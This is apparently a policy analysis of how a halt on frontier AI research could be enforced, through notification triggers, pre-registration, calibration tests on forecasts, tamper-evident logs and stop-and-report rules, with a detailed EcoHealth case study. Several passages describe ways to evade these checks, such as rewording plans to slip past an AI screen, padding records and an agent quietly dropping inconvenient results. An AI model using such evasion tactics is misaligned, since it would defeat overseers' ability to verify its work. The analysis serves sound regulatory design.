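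Compute is easier to verify. Merger law relies on a similar kind of fact, since the duty to file depends on the value of the deal, and in some cases the size of the companies, rather than on whether the merger will harm competition. But compute is a poor guide to the gain. The draft's reporting level of 1e22 FLOP would miss the experiment that gained 1.6x, along with about half the innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. Lowering the trigger to 1e20 FLOP would catch more of them, but many student projects would then need a notice, since a single H100 performs that much computation in about 28 hours on Scher and colleagues' assumptions.

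A trigger could also depend on the subject of the research. The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" contains a suitable list, which includes model architectures, optimizers, data curation and training algorithms. A researcher can easily check whether a project falls under one of these headings, but a large part of machine learning does, so even a harmless comparison of learning-rate schedules would require notice. The definition also leaves out methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. A better way of using a finished model would therefore not require notice, however much it improved performance.

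### The approved-technique list

Researchers can also check whether an experiment departs from methods that the reviewing body already knows. Such a trigger could be based on the draft's AI Technique Whitelist, a list of approved methods that the agreement's technical body maintains, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Training runs above 1e22 FLOP may use only listed techniques, and inspectors check the code before the run starts. Scher and colleagues also want to use the list to detect violations, since a novel method in a medium-sized run would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

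The draft prohibits unlisted techniques in runs above 1e22 FLOP, and its list has no effect on smaller runs. A law could instead use the list as a filing trigger, letting researchers try an unlisted technique at any scale as long as they gave notice and waited. Someone with a new optimizer would check the list and file if it wasn't there, without having to forecast anything. Experiments with listed techniques could start immediately. The reviewing body could then concentrate on unfamiliar methods, where it would expect to find an advance comparable to the transformer.

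This is probably the best of the factual triggers, but large gains don't always come from new techniques. The Chinchilla recipe needed no new component, so every technique in it could have been on the list. A list that simply named AdamW would also exempt the change to one setting that doubled AdamW's speed in tests by Wen, Hall and colleagues. If the list also specified approved settings, researchers would have to file in both cases, but also for a lot of ordinary tuning.

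Adding a technique to the list of those exempt from notification raises the forecasting problem again. The technical body would want evidence that the gain is small, which requires an experiment, and that experiment would itself exceed the limit if the gain turned out to be large. The body would have to either run such tests under its own control or list only techniques already in wide use. The second policy is safer and simpler, but the list would stay close to the methods in use when the agreement began, and a growing share of harmless research would require notice.

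### Asking for a ruling in advance

Researchers will often be unsure whether a plan needs a notice, for example when a small variation on a listed optimizer might count as a new technique. They could ask the draft's Research Controls division, whose answers could serve as *advance rulings*, official decisions on how the law applies to a plan that no one has yet carried out. Each government would also have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and tells them which work the rules cover.

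The division could give a firm answer about facts, such as whether the variation counts as the listed optimizer and so needs no notice, but not about the gain. A letter stating that the experiment will stay below 1.5x would only be another forecast, made by people who may know less about the project than the researcher.

The staff who handle US merger filings give informal, nonbinding advice on the filing rules, including whether companies have to report a deal. A researcher facing criminal penalties would want something more dependable. A binding answer on whether to file seems reasonable because it concerns facts that both sides can see. But a binding answer on whether the gain will exceed 1.5x would amount to a safe harbor, because the researcher couldn't then be punished for exceeding that threshold unexpectedly.

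The draft doesn't set a deadline for the division's answers or make them binding. Because the boundaries can move, a researcher might receive a favourable answer in March and find the same work restricted in May. A fair system would let work continue under the earlier answer for a time, unless the reviewing body had found a serious risk.

### Why notification works for mergers and failed for EU agreements

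The US merger system can handle its workload because large mergers are fairly rare. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, companies reported 2,006 transactions in 3,851 filings. The agencies could have issued a second request in 1,944 of those transactions.

| Stage, fiscal year 2025 | Transactions | Share of 1,944 |
|---|---|---|
| One agency opened an initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
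| The agency issued a second request | 41 | 2.1% |

In the same year, the agencies took their first public action against 16 reported transactions, including those that the companies abandoned or restructured in response to objections. The pattern is a bit like the research example, in which the forecaster flags 16% of plans and 2% cross. Unlike the forecaster, merger investigators can narrow the pool with evidence about the companies and their markets.

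Reported transactions rose from 1,637 in 2020 to 3,520 in 2021, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66, so their share fell from 3.0% to 1.9%. The extra mergers may have been less worrying, or the agencies may not have had the staff to investigate as large a share as before. A research regulator would face the same pressure on its staff whenever a new idea led every laboratory to pursue similar work.

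Agencies can also lengthen the wait in practice by not granting companies' requests to end it early. They granted 1,102 of 1,374 such requests in 2016, none of 780 in 2023, and 265 of 911 in 2025. A law meant to clear harmless plans quickly therefore depends on the agency continuing to grant early clearance.

A regulator that demands longer notices may have to justify the extra cost of compliance. The FTC introduced a more detailed form in February 2025, and a federal judge in Texas struck it down a year later. *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay*, an account of the case by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports the FTC's estimate that compliance would cost three times as much as under the old form. The judge held that the agency hadn't shown that the benefits reasonably outweighed this extra cost. The FTC has appealed. A research regulator would have trouble showing that the benefits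 of longer notices outweighed their cost if more than nine out of ten flagged plans were lawful.

Filing costs matter much more for experiments than for mergers. In 2025, companies generally had to report a merger only if it was worth more than $126.4 million. The typical experiment in Wang and colleagues' records cost about $127. A filing that takes a lawyer one afternoon would be a trivial expense for a merger of that size, but it could easily cost more than the experiment.

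The European Union used notification for a more routine kind of business decision, then abandoned it. EU law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, except for some that bring benefits. Under rules from 1962, companies notified the European Commission of their agreements to obtain this exception. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2002) ended this practice. According to its preamble, notification imposed "considerable costs" on companies and kept the Commission from concentrating on the most serious violations. Companies now assess their own agreements, and national courts and authorities can apply the exception as well as the prohibition.

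The European Commission (2009) later explained that abolishing notification let it put more resources into fighting cartels. Members of a secret cartel have good reason not to notify anyone, so a system built around notices directs officials' attention to companies with less to hide. Research notices could have the same effect, because someone who intended to break the law wouldn't file, and reviewers would spend their time on paperwork from careful laboratories.

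Self-assessment isn't a good replacement for notification in research, though, because a researcher can't examine a gain that nobody has measured, whereas a company can read its own agreement and study its market before signing. Authorities can also end an unlawful agreement after finding it, but they can't make people forget a training method. The more useful lesson from the EU is to keep the notification trigger narrow enough that officials have time to look for people who don't file.

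### How many reviewers it would take

If each notice takes 10 days of a reviewer's time and a reviewer works 230 days a year, the 161 flagged plans from the example would require about seven years of one reviewer's work. All these figures are illustrative.

161 notices × 10 days = 1,610 reviewer-days

1,610 ÷ 230 = 7 reviewers

Seven people could run a small reviewing office. If laboratories planned 100,000 experiments a year and the same share needed notices, the office would need 700 people.

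16,100 notices × 10 days ÷ 230 = 700 reviewers

Nobody has published a count of such experiments, but 100,000 isn't an extreme assumption. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so 100,000 experiments would mean 20 per person. A halt would reduce that number, while a broad subject trigger would add university researchers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

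Recruiting reviewers would be harder than funding them. A reviewer who can judge whether a new optimizer might yield a 1.5x gain could also work at a leading laboratory, and 700 reviewers would equal 14% of the staff at the leading companies. A halt might free some of that staff for review work by putting them out of their jobs. But the reviewing body would then depend on former frontier researchers, many of whom would know the applicants personally.

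Catching 19 of the 20 crossings in the example would require examining 460 of every 1,000 plans. For 100,000 experiments, that would take 2,000 reviewers.

Even a fully staffed office would miss projects that unexpectedly cross the capability threshold without triggering notification, like the six in the example. If the law relied only on notification, the researchers would have met every duty and would be free to use what they found. A broader factual trigger would bring some of the six plans to a reviewer, who would probably clear them because they would look ordinary to the reviewer too.

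### Could AI systems do the screening?

Automated screening would at least be cheap. At the prices in Wang and colleagues' tests, forecasting each of 100,000 plans once would cost under $40,000. A language model could also check plans against the approved-technique list and pass doubtful cases to a human.

AI systems are getting better at the relevant skills. A 2026 report from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes an Anthropic experiment in which the company's models clearly outperformed humans who had the same time to speed up the training of an AI model. In another Anthropic project, models spent several days proposing and testing ideas on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. Models that can do this work should be able to read a research plan and understand its aim.

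The same evidence suggests that the workload will grow. If AI agents raised the number of planned experiments from 100,000 to a million and the forecaster were no more accurate, it would flag 161,000 plans, and reviewing them by hand would take 7,000 people. The AI would therefore have to take over the ten-day review as well as the first screening. An agent can choose its next experiment minutes after seeing the last result, so under a waiting period designed for people it would spend nearly all of its time waiting.

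Running more experiments does not necessarily lead to more crossings. The Institute for Progress notes that, as of August 2026, measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. If agents planned 10,000 experiments instead of 1,000, but still only 20 would cross the threshold, the same forecaster would catch 14 of those 20 and wrongly flag 1,497 others.

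14 ÷ (14 + 1,497) = 0.9%

Fewer than one flag in 100 would then lead to a crossing, down from about one in 11. People who see that many false alarms tend to stop reading carefully.

The screen would also be least reliable where the stakes are highest. Jaffe and Sherburn's forecasting tests covered mostly conventional work, so they don't show whether a model would recognise a plan as unusual as the transformer. Technique lists have the opposite weakness, since they would catch an entirely new component but let through new combinations of old ones, which agents often produce. Using both would catch some of what each misses.

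Laboratories could also learn to get around the screen. With access to a similar model, they could reword a plan until it no longer raised a flag. Inspectors could make this harder by reading the code instead of a summary and by sending a random sample of unflagged plans to human reviewers. The random checks would also help the reviewing body estimate how many crossings the screen was missing.

The Institute for Progress proposes a different way to control the pace of automated research. Governments would identify the research activities likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them in advance. When a company's activity passed its threshold, the government would encourage the company to shift resources from that activity to safety work or to applying existing systems. Measuring a company's activities is easier than judging every plan. But this approach would allow individual experiments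 that produce large gains, so it couldn't replace notification in a strict halt.

### Delay, secrecy and the file of promising ideas

The delay would fall mostly on lawful research. Of the 161 flagged plans, 147 stay below the threshold, so a 30-day wait for each would delay permitted experiments by a total of 4,410 days. Supporters of a halt may accept this, especially if they want research to slow down anyway. But the wait would favour laboratories that ignore the rule over those that follow it, and one of the Institute for Progress's criteria for good policy is that it shouldn't systematically disadvantage cautious companies. Penalties for failing to file could reduce the imbalance. In merger law they reach $53,088 a day, although the agencies generally don't seek them for a first, accidental failure that the company promptly corrects.

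A waiting period also has to prevent researchers from starting early under another name. In one merger case, an oil company let its buyers take over important parts of its daily operations before the waiting period ended, and the companies agreed to pay a $5.6 million penalty. The equivalent in research would be to run most of the experiment as a "preliminary test". The law would have to define when an experiment begins. Small pilots would be hard to classify, since they improve the forecast of the capability gain but may themselves cross the capability threshold.

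Disclosure is a bigger concern for companies, because an unpublished training method can be one of their most valuable secrets. US merger filings are exempt from public-records requests, though the agencies may use them in legal proceedings and Congress can obtain them. The draft agreement requires supervised access to training data, logs of who has seen the data and protection against copying. But its technical body would share information about declared training runs with the United States and China, so that each could verify compliance independently. If research notices were shared in the same way, each government could learn the plans of the other country's laboratories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information.

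That risk is greater for research notices than for the training runs in the draft. Developers may use only approved techniques in those runs, so the code should contain no new methods. Research notices would consist almost entirely of new methods, and the filing trigger would already have selected the promising ones. In the example, someone who stole the file would have 14 of the year's 20 crossings and could run all 161 plans for about $20,000, at $127 an experiment. A list of refused plans would reduce that cost further.

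The reviewing body could reduce the danger by leaving the detailed plans at the laboratory, where reviewers would read them under supervision, and keeping only a short record of its decision. It could also divide the work so that no reviewer saw every laboratory's best ideas. Neither measure would stop a reviewer from remembering a method and using it in a later job. Under the draft, inspectors would already monitor the employment of people who used to do restricted research, and they would have to monitor the reviewing body's former staff as well.

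## Pre-registering the plan and the forecast

To pre-register an experiment, the researcher files a time-stamped record before starting it. The record gives the method, baseline, scale and compute budget, along with the gain they expect and the probability that it will exceed the threshold. The researcher can then start immediately without approval, so pre-registration alone does not stop any experiments. In the example of 1,000 planned experiments, all 20 that exceed the threshold would go ahead, whereas notification would give a reviewing body the chance to stop 14 of them.

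Suppose a researcher records a forecast of 1.1x with a 2% chance of exceeding 1.5x, and the experiment gains 1.6x. The record is then useful because it shows that the forecast existed before the run and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the researcher believed it. Someone who privately put the chance at 30% could have written 2%, and the record would look the same. A high figure is more believable than a low one, since few people exaggerate their own chance of breaking the law.

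*Reproducibility* (2025) says that AI conferences and journals don't currently require pre-registration and argues that they should. Pre-registration would let reviewers distinguish a prediction from an explanation the researcher thought of after seeing the data. A court applying an effect-based rule would need to make the same distinction, because a 1.6x gain can look obvious once someone has measured it.

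### Scher's proposal

Scher proposes a version that adds a review. Organisations and researchers whose lawful work resembles prohibited research would register their plans with the authorities that verify the halt, who would screen them, perhaps automatically to keep delays short. He cites as precedents the boards that review US research on human subjects and the Food and Drug Administration's review of clinical trials, but thinks an automated system could be much faster than either.

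He expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations, since a team that had misunderstood the rules would find out before starting. It might also make violations harder to excuse. If everyone has to register, a violation means either that the authorities misclassified a plan or that the researcher evaded registration, which is itself a flagrant violation.

Both arguments work best when the law restricts a topic or a method, because a reviewer can then find the violation in the plan. Scher doesn't take a position on which research a halt should prohibit, and he counts the difficulty of predicting a project's effects as an obstacle to this proposal. Under an effect-based rule, that difficulty creates a third possibility, in which the researcher registers the plan, the screeners approve it on the best evidence available, and the gain is larger than anyone expected. Screening could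 even help a researcher who did expect the gain, because they could point out that the authorities had read and approved the plan.

The argument that registration limits excuses is stronger for unregistered work. If registration is not required, a laboratory caught with a 1.6x result can say it ran a minor test that had a surprising outcome. A duty to register makes the missing record an offence, which a court can establish without measuring any gain.

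If nobody needs to screen the plan, the laboratory can also keep it secret. It would send the register only a *hash*, a short string computed from the document that changes if anyone alters a single character. The register would then contain no ideas worth stealing, unlike the file of promising plans that notification creates. If the reviewing body later asked for the document, it could use the hash to confirm that the laboratory hadn't rewritten it. But a laboratory could file hashes of two documents for the same run, one giving a 2% chance of crossing and the other 60%, and disclose whichever document suited the result. To prevent this, the register would have to accept only one hash per run, and the reviewing body would have to choose which documents to see.

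### Checking forecasts against results

A reviewing body can compare a large number of forecasts with what happened, though it can't inspect the beliefs behind them. Suppose a laboratory states a 2% chance of crossing the threshold for each of 200 experiments. If those estimates are right, it should expect four crossings.

200 × 0.02 = 4

If the experiments are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability that any other number of them cross. C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k experiments cross.

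P(12 or more) = sum over k from 12 to 200 of C(200, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(200 − k) ≈ 0.0008

An honest and accurate laboratory would therefore have 12 or more crossings in fewer than one in a thousand such sets of experiments. A laboratory with 12 crossings very probably stated probabilities that were too low. The reviewing body would still have to find out whether it lied or was bad at forecasting.

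One crossing is almost no evidence that an estimate was wrong. Even if every estimate is right, there is a 98% chance of at least one crossing among the 200. If the reviewing body thinks that one laboratory in ten writes 2% when the true figure is 4%, a crossing in a single experiment raises the probability that the laboratory running it is one of them from 10% to only 18%.

(0.10 × 0.04) ÷ (0.10 × 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 18%

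Bank supervisors already use a test like this to check banks' forecasts of trading losses, as described in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the international standards for banks. A bank uses a model to estimate a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, and supervisors count how often it does so over 250 days. They place the model in a green zone if the count is four or fewer, an amber zone if it is five to nine, and a red zone if it is ten or more.

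The committee rejected a single cut-off because any cut-off would reject some accurate models or accept some inaccurate ones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and still accept 12.8% of models with a true exception rate of 3%. No single cut-off for the laboratory test would avoid both mistakes either.

| Alarm if, out of 200 | True chance 2%, as stated | True chance 4% | True chance 6% |
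|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more cross | 10.9% | 69% | 96% |
| 12 or more cross | 0.08% | 11% | 54% |

An honest laboratory would almost never trigger an alarm set at 12, but a laboratory that reported probabilities at half their true values would escape detection about nine times in ten. Under the committee's method, the amber zone for these 200 forecasts would start at 7 and the red zone at 13. A research regulator could copy the graded response too. Banks in the amber zone can present more information about their models, and they must hold more capital as exceptions increase. A laboratory in the amber zone might have to explain its forecasts and accept that reviewers will adjust its later ones upward.

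The test also assumes that outcomes are independent, and banks can come closer to meeting that assumption than laboratories can. Suppose the 200 experiments are really 20 ideas with ten variants each, and all the variants of an idea cross or fail together. The expected number of crossings is still four, but two successful ideas are now enough to produce 20 crossings. An honest laboratory would therefore have 12 or more crossings about 6% of the time instead of 0.08%.

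A laboratory could also pad its record with trivial experiments. If 50 of its experiments each have a true 8% chance of crossing, it could add 150 that have practically no chance, such as reruns of old work with new random seeds, and forecast 2% for all 200. The expected number of crossings is four, which matches the forecasts, so the test will almost never detect that the laboratory understated the risk of each important experiment by a factor of four.

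The reviewing body could sort experiments into groups before seeing the results and test each group separately. In the serious group, the expected number of crossings would be one under the stated figures and four under the true ones. Four or more crossings would have a probability of about 1.8% under the stated figures, so observing four would be suspicious but not conclusive. Smaller groups make padding harder but weaken the test.

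Even without padding, forecasts can be accurate on average and still be useless. In the example of 1,000 experiments, 2% cross, so a laboratory that can't tell which ones will cross could write 2% every time and pass. The reviewing body also needs to check that experiments with higher stated probabilities cross more often.

### Registration in clinical trials

Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has required researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling the first participant. In *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025) measured compliance among 347 trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, the UK, Germany and Canada approved in 2016. Because they started from the committees' files, they could count trials that never appeared in a register or a journal.

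| | Industry sponsor | Other sponsor | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered in advance | 92.3% | 76.5% | 84.7% |
| Registered late | 5.0% | 14.5% | 9.5% |
| Never registered | 2.8% | 9.0% | 5.8% |

The shares of late and missing registrations were almost the same as for trials approved in 2012. Other places started lower but have improved. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that the share of trials registered in advance rose from 52% for those completed in 2014 to 71% for those completed in 2017.

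*Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) examined 176 trials that researchers hadn't properly registered in advance. They had registered 146 of them late, with a median delay of 193 days. Journals published 155 of the 176, and only 24 of those papers explicitly disclosed the registration problem. When The BMJ asked researchers with late-registered trials whether they had registered in advance, 60 of the 72 who answered wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question or confused registration with ethics approval. But researchers also had little reason to fear breaking the registration rule, since 96 of the published papers appeared in journals that claimed to follow it.

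Later edits can also make a registration look better than it was. Holst and Carlisle (2024), in *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, checked the edit histories of 11,908 trials. In 235 of them (2%), someone had changed the start date, usually after the trial had ended, and the change made a late registration appear to be on time. Holst and Carlisle have no evidence of intent, and some edits may be honest corrections. They could find the changes only because the register keeps old versions.

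Researchers also change what they measure. The review *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) estimated that the main outcome differed between the register and the published paper in 29% to 37% of studies. That includes changes the researchers disclosed. Comparing a paper with the latest register entry misses some changes. In a sample of 292 German trials, *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* found 41 in which the paper matched the latest entry but researchers had changed that entry after the study began.

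Medical researchers usually benefit from a large effect, but under an effect-based rule AI researchers would benefit from a smaller one. A researcher who had just measured 1.6x would want a comparison that gave 1.4x, and could get it by choosing a stronger baseline or a benchmark on which the new method did less well. The record would therefore have to specify the comparison in advance, and the register would have to keep every version of the record.

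Registration deadlines would need to be stricter than in medicine. US law gives some trials 21 days after the first enrolment to register, but a small AI experiment can finish in less than a day. A laboratory could run the experiment first, see the gain, and then register only harmless projects. Journals can't enforce registration before the experiment if publishing prohibited research is already illegal. Operators of monitored clusters could enforce it by refusing any job without a registration number, but small private clusters would escape this check.

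### When the plan changes every hour

An AI agent may revise its plan many times a day, whereas a clinical trial can follow one plan for years. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) applies the usual scientific solution to studies of such agents, which is to let researchers run pilots freely if they state where the real test begins. Researchers label any unexpected finding as exploratory and register a separate study to confirm it.

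Registering a confirmatory study after exploratory work protects readers from false discoveries, but an effect-based rule applies to real ones. An exploratory run, like a pilot study, can itself cross the rule's threshold, whatever it is called. By the time the researcher registers the confirmatory study, the forecast will be excellent, but it will come much too late to prevent that.

Writing the records is the easier part. In *rTaste* (2026), a test of research judgement, AI agents registered more than 400 proposed experiments on a fixed form. Each proposal gave a hypothesis, a method, an expected running time and one statistic with a threshold for success. A reviewing body could use almost the same form, with an added field for the probability of crossing the threshold. An agent could fill one in before every run, but if each run depended on the previous result, the forecasts would be far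 from independent.

Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, suggest registering the rules for changing the plan instead of every step. The record would state which methods the agent may search, which decisions it may make in response to results, and when it must stop. Anything outside those limits would need an amendment, and the agent couldn't approve its own. The record would also list the expected runs. If the plan called for 24 and only 20 succeeded, the agent would have to account for the other four, so it couldn't quietly drop an inconvenient result. Most of this exists only as a design. Waks and Glocker have working software that handles admitting and retrying runs, but they have not yet built general enforcement for changing plans.

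They did test whether a reviewer needs the original plan. They made eight pairs of study files, each with one sound file and one containing a deliberate fault, and showed each file separately to 18 AI judges. At least 16 judges spotted each fault that left a contradiction in the file, such as unequal budgets for the methods being compared. When the fault was a missing result that the plan had required, only one judge noticed. A simple program that had the plan caught all eight faults. The comparison wasn't fair, because the program also had a rule written for each fault, but it makes sense that reviewers can't notice a missing result if they don't know to expect it.

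A broad plan makes the forecast harder to interpret. In the example of 1,000 experiments, an unflagged experiment has a 0.7% chance of crossing. If the plan lets an agent run 100 such experiments and their results are independent, the chance that at least one crosses is about 50%.

1 − 0.993^100 ≈ 0.50

The agent's owner could truthfully call each run low-risk while expecting half of all series of runs to cross the threshold. To prevent this, the law would have to require the owner to state a probability for the whole series and limit how many runs one record can cover.

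### Signed logs in place of written plans

If plans change too fast for anyone to write them down, software can record what the researcher or agent does. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI research agents kept records that they could add to but not rewrite, and they recorded each plan before running the experiments that used it. But the agents kept these records themselves. A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), warns that experiment trackers log only what they are set up to log, and that nothing forces anyone to compare the log with the agent's account. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an AI research assistant whose software keeps the records instead of the agent. The software compares the working folder before and after each command to see what changed.

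Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, point out that pre-registration commits a researcher to a plan but doesn't connect the reported numbers to an actual run. Their tool, K-Veritas, starts the experiment and monitors it from outside. It records the code, printed results and hardware use, then computes a hash of the whole session. An independent service signs the hash without seeing the code or data, using a key the researcher doesn't have. Anyone can later check the signature, and changing even one digit of a result would make it invalid.

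The service also counts every run made under the tool, including failed and interrupted ones, which makes it harder to hide a crossing among discarded attempts. For AI agents, the software logs each specified action, such as editing a file or sending a message, before it takes effect. Each entry links to the one before it, so nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

The researcher can still run an experiment without the tool. Keita and Homan also acknowledge that someone who controls the operating system can feed it false information, and that a thief with the signing key could approve anything. A genuine log can also describe a bad experiment. If a researcher deliberately cripples the new method to bring its gain below 1.5x, the log will record the misleading score, although the code may reveal the trick. Scher's options for keeping records include a signed ledger of an organisation's code,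 which inspectors would audit later. He thinks record-keeping would be easier to introduce than full-time auditors in laboratories but would provide weaker evidence of compliance.

A log can replace the written plan but not the stated probability, because it doesn't contain the researcher's forecast. A language model could easily make its own forecast from the code at the start of each run. If a laboratory's stated probabilities were consistently lower than the model's and its experiments kept crossing the threshold, investigators would have good reason to look at the laboratory's internal messages. The model's forecast couldn't show what the researcher believed, since the researcher might know about earlier results that the model hadn't seen.

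A log is better evidence of what the researcher could have known during the run. If the software prints interim scores, their timestamps show when a large gain first became visible and how long the experiment continued afterward.

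## Stopping and reporting once a gain appears

A log that shows when a large gain became visible is useful to a court only if the researcher had a duty to act at that point. A *stop-and-report rule* creates that duty. The researcher runs the experiment in stages, and if an interim result passes a set level, they must halt the work, secure the code and results, and notify the reviewing body. The rule requires no forecast, so it can also cover experiments whose plans looked harmless, such as the six that unexpectedly crossed the threshold in the example of 1,000 experiments. It works only if the gain appears before the last stage.

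### A trigger set below the threshold

Suppose a researcher tests a new optimizer at four scales, each ten times the one before. The gains are illustrative, and the times rest on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about 16 H100s.

| Compute | Gain | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1e18 FLOP | 1.10x | 1 minute |
| 1e19 FLOP | 1.25x | 11 minutes |
| 1e20 FLOP | 1.42x | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 1e21 FLOP | not yet run | 18 hours |

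Each tenfold increase in compute has multiplied the gain by about 1.136. If that continues, the last run will cross the 1.5x threshold.

1.42 × 1.136 ≈ 1.61

With a trigger at 1.3x, the researcher has to stop after the third run. By then the new method has used about 11% of the compute that the last run would need, and nobody has measured a gain above 1.5x.

The projection is uncertain even if the trend is steady. If each of the three gains has a random error of 11%, the figure estimated earlier from Wang and colleagues' repeated runs, a steady trend would give the last run only about a two in three chance of exceeding 1.5x.

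If the threshold applies to each run at its own scale, the researcher hasn't broken the rule, because the highest gain was 1.42x. If the law sets a reference scale of 1e21 FLOP, the method probably crosses the threshold, but a court would have only the projection as evidence, and a one-in-three chance of error is far too high for a criminal conviction. Treating the projection as a crossing would also give researchers a reason to skip the small runs, which produce the warning. It makes more sense for the law to treat reaching the trigger as lawful, and to punish researchers who then continue or fail to report.

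The researcher then lawfully knows a method that probably gives a 1.6x gain. A laboratory could exploit this by running hundreds of ideas up to the trigger and reporting each one. It would then have a list of its best candidates to use when the halt ended. Stopping prevents the final measurement but not the discovery, so the law would also need to control what the researcher does with the method afterward.

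A fixed trigger also stops some harmless work, because some gains shrink as models grow. A method that would gain 1.40x, 1.29x and 1.19x at the first three scales would, on that trend, gain about 1.1x at the fourth, but the researcher would have to stop after the first minute and would never see the decline. The reviewing body could let such work continue under supervision, but this would require another review.

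The law could instead apply the trigger to the projected gain at 1e21 FLOP. Work could then continue on the method whose gain shrinks with scale, once there were enough results to show the trend. Two results are too few for that. In the first example, the runs at 1e18 and 1e19 FLOP already project to a 1.6x gain, but with the same 11% errors the plausible range is roughly 1.1x to 2.3x. A fixed trigger is cruder but easier to check, because with a projection two competent teams could fit different curves to the same results and disagree about whether the researcher had to stop.

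The law would also have to keep the stages close together by limiting how much larger each run can be than the last. A gain just below 1.3x needs to grow by only about 15% to pass 1.5x (1.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.15). If each run is ten times larger than the last, the optimizer's gain grows by 13.6% per run, so it can't go from below 1.3x to above 1.5x in one run. If each run is a hundred times larger, the gain grows by 29% and could go from a lawful 1.25x to above 1.5x in one run.

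### The condition on EcoHealth's grant

The closest real case comes from virology. In 2014, the infectious-disease institute (NIAID) of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, a grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would emerge in people. The Wuhan Institute of Virology in China did part of the work. A few months after the grant, the White House paused new funding for research "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air.

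In 2016, NIAID suspected that EcoHealth's plans to build *chimeric* viruses, which combine parts of different viruses, might fall under the pause. In a letter that was released in 2022, NIAID asked EcoHealth itself to determine whether each virus was reasonably anticipated to be more dangerous than natural MERS. According to the *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024), which sets out the Department of Health and Human Services' case against EcoHealth, EcoHealth replied that it thought the viruses were highly unlikely to be harmful. It offered to stop and inform NIAID if one of them grew faster than certain benchmarks, or grew more efficiently in human airway cells.

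NIAID decided that the pause didn't apply and made the growth benchmark a condition of the grant, leaving out the airway-cell test. The condition set a limit of "1 log", a tenfold increase, and its wording changed over time. EcoHealth may not have come up with that number, since a spokesperson quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation said that other MERS and SARS projects had similar wording in 2015 and 2016.

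| | Award notice, November 2016 | Award notice, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare growth with | The parental backbone strain | Wild-type strains |
| Limit | More than 1 log greater | More than 1 log greater |
| Duty to stop | All experiments with these viruses | None, but further research may need review |
| Duty to report | To two NIAID officials and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee | To two NIAID officials |
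| Deadline | None stated | "Immediately" |

NIAID also mistakenly left the condition out of the May 2017 notice, but HHS maintains that the condition applied throughout. NIAID restored the duty to stop when it gave EcoHealth a new grant in June 2020.

The disputed result came from an experiment at the Wuhan institute in *humanized* mice, which carry a human gene. According to PolitiFact, one engineered virus reached a viral load 1,000 to 10,000 times that of WIV1, the parent strain. HHS writes only that the experiment "possibly" exceeded the limit. NIH (2021) told Congress that the viruses studied under the grant could not have become the virus that causes COVID-19.

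Part of the uncertainty comes from the condition itself. It limited "growth", whereas HHS describes the result as viral "activity" and PolitiFact describes it as viral load. It didn't specify how or when after infection to measure growth, or whether a large increase in one group of mice was enough. In their *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022), addressed to a senior NIH official, members of Congress took the condition to cover any group of mice.

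The two sides also disagreed about whether EcoHealth had reported the result. NIH found it in the grant's fifth annual report, which was due in September 2019 and arrived in August 2021. EcoHealth replied that it had already reported the same experiment in its fourth report, in April 2018. If so, NIH had the data before it renewed the grant that June, and the experiment took place before the 2018 wording existed. NIH's experts compared the figures and text and concluded that the two reports more likely than not described different experiments.

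The Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks could have settled the question. NIH asked EcoHealth for them in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth had no copies and passed the requests on to Wuhan, but NIH never received the notebooks.

The HHS Office of Inspector General (2023) audited the grant without judging the science. Its report, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards*, faulted both NIH and EcoHealth. The office agreed with NIH that including a result in an annual report doesn't count as immediate notification, but found that NIH had never explained how EcoHealth should give that notification or how quickly. NIH's rules also required it to follow up on a late report within 30 days, but it waited nearly two years.

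EcoHealth blamed the delay on being locked out of NIH's reporting system. Its president, Peter Daszak, testified that staff had repeatedly called and emailed the grants officer without getting an answer, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024). The auditors found no messages about technical trouble, and HHS says there was no lockout, citing system logs that record someone using Daszak's account to add to the report in May 2020.

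The sanctions came slowly. NIH cancelled the whole grant in April 2020, amid allegations about the origin of COVID-19, but reversed that decision in July and suspended the work instead. NIH (2022) ended the Wuhan institute's share of the grant because the institute had failed to comply with its terms. NIH resumed funding EcoHealth the same year, beginning with $653,392, and a letter from the Office of Senator Joni Ernst (2022) criticised the decision. HHS barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years in September 2023. In May 2024 HHS suspended EcoHealth and proposed to bar it too, about five years after the end of the period the disputed report covered.

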